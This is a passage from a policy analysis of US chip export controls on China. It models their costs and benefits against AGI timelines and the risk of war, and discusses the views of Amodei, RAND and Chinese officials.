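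These benefits change the inequality. If B is the yearly military and intelligence benefit, denial pays when

P × G + T × B > T × C.

If B is larger than C, denial is worthwhile even if AGI never comes. Otherwise, the chance of AGI has to make up the difference. With a B of 0.5, the 8-year case in the first table goes from breaking even to a clear gain, 12 against 8, but the 20-year case still falls short, 11 against 20. Nobody has measured B or C well enough to say which is larger. Graylin concedes that controls could gain time in a war, but he would limit them to military uses and weapons of mass destruction. This would keep much of B and reduce C, though narrow controls are hard to enforce because the same chip can run a shopping assistant or a missile simulation.

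### Why a short timeline also raises the cost

So far we have assumed that C is the same every year, which is unrealistic. Most of China's retaliation came soon after new American measures, so the cost depends more on how often Washington tightens the rules than on how long it keeps them. Since the truce, the older controls have stayed in place with little new retaliation.

On the estimates already given, raising the risk of a war over Taiwan by one percentage point has an expected cost roughly thirty times that of a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports. The risk of war would probably be highest when AGI seemed close, because a Chinese leader who expected an American breakthrough within months might see an attack as a last chance to prevent it. A leader who expected AGI in 2045 would have little reason to attack in 2027.

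Suppose the nearness of AGI raises the yearly cost of denial from 1 to 5. In the 3-year case, denial would then cost 15 and gain 12, so it would no longer be worthwhile. It would break even at a yearly cost of 4. People who favour controls because AGI is near need to show that the added danger is smaller than the added value of the lead, and a short timeline doesn't show that by itself.

Diplomacy is also harder if AGI is near. In RAND's repeated game, caution is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Triolo wrote in mid-2025 that the next 24 months would be critical for agreeing on guardrails. About three-quarters of that time has passed, and the new incident channel still has no announced rules. The forum post expresses doubt that fights over hardware are worth having if AGI is very near, because preventing a loss of control would then depend on global cooperation.

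Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. By Rhodium Group's account, the company reasons that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if something else is slowing China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Controls would then be valuable because they let the leader be careful, even if the lead was never long enough to dominate anyone. But this benefit exists only if American companies use the lead to slow down, and Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

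### Keeping the controls without the race rhetoric

Washington could keep its chip controls, justify them by citing weapons and spying, and stop saying that one country will win AI permanently. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

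Less talk of a decisive AI race could reduce the added risk of war, the most serious harm, by giving Chinese leaders less reason to fear domination. It would also take away the argument American companies prefer to use against regulation.

Most of the trade costs would remain if the United States kept its technology controls but justified them differently. According to Richards and Hanacek in *Elemental Leverage*, China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, warned in August 2025 that China would restrict metal exports if the United States kept tightening those controls. His condition concerned the controls themselves, whatever Americans said about them. China's first licensing requirements for gallium and germanium exports also suggest this, since they followed American rules that officials had justified on military grounds. Nvidia would still lose sales, and China would still want its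 own chips.

Beijing's response to Amodei in September 2026 shows how hard it would be to change the tone without changing policy. His essay called for slower development and for coordination with authoritarian governments, but it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. The Chinese commerce ministry described it as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in the field (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

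This was not a clean test, because Amodei had openly said that he wanted to preserve America's lead and the ministry treated a private citizen's essay as government policy. But Liu Shaoshan, one of the Chinese researchers consulted by the state newspaper Global Times, did object to the language itself. Liu said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This matters for the risk of conflict because strategic infrastructure is a target in a crisis.

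Washington would also have trouble making the new message believable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to push China back and reach AGI first, and officials in Beijing can read it. Changing the controls would be more convincing than changing how U.S. officials talk about them. But loosening controls on chips for running models, as Triolo suggests, would weaken what supporters of the 2025 H20 ban saw as the last choke point in hardware, since reasoning models and agents need so much computing power to run.

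The Trump administration did roughly the reverse when it approved chip sales. It kept the language that may alarm Beijing but gave up part of the lead. Rhodium Group thinks continued wavering is the most likely course, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation. In the inequality, wavering lowers P without lowering C as much, because gaps in enforcement let more chips through and each new restriction can still provoke China.

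### Preparing for any arrival date

Some RAND analysts would rely less on forecasts. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd advise national security leaders to prepare for an AI crisis this decade, whether they are optimistic or sceptical about the technology. Frelinger and Mueller go further with their AGI Rideout strategy. They think an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would itself seriously endanger the United States.

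Their model is the changes that made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. The United States would likewise make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It would also try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible for afterwards. These preparations are useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045.

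The strategy would also affect the case for chip controls. A country that could withstand its rival's AGI would lose less by coming second, so G would be smaller. Its rival would gain less from attacking first, which should reduce C. Both effects make the choice about controls matter less, and the remaining case for them would rest more on their ordinary military benefits.

Rideout has costs of its own, including protection for data centres and new defences against weapons that don't exist yet. It also doesn't slow AI development, because Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress. If Amodei is right that safety researchers need another year or two, the strategy would leave the United States better prepared for a Chinese AGI than for an American one that nobody could control.
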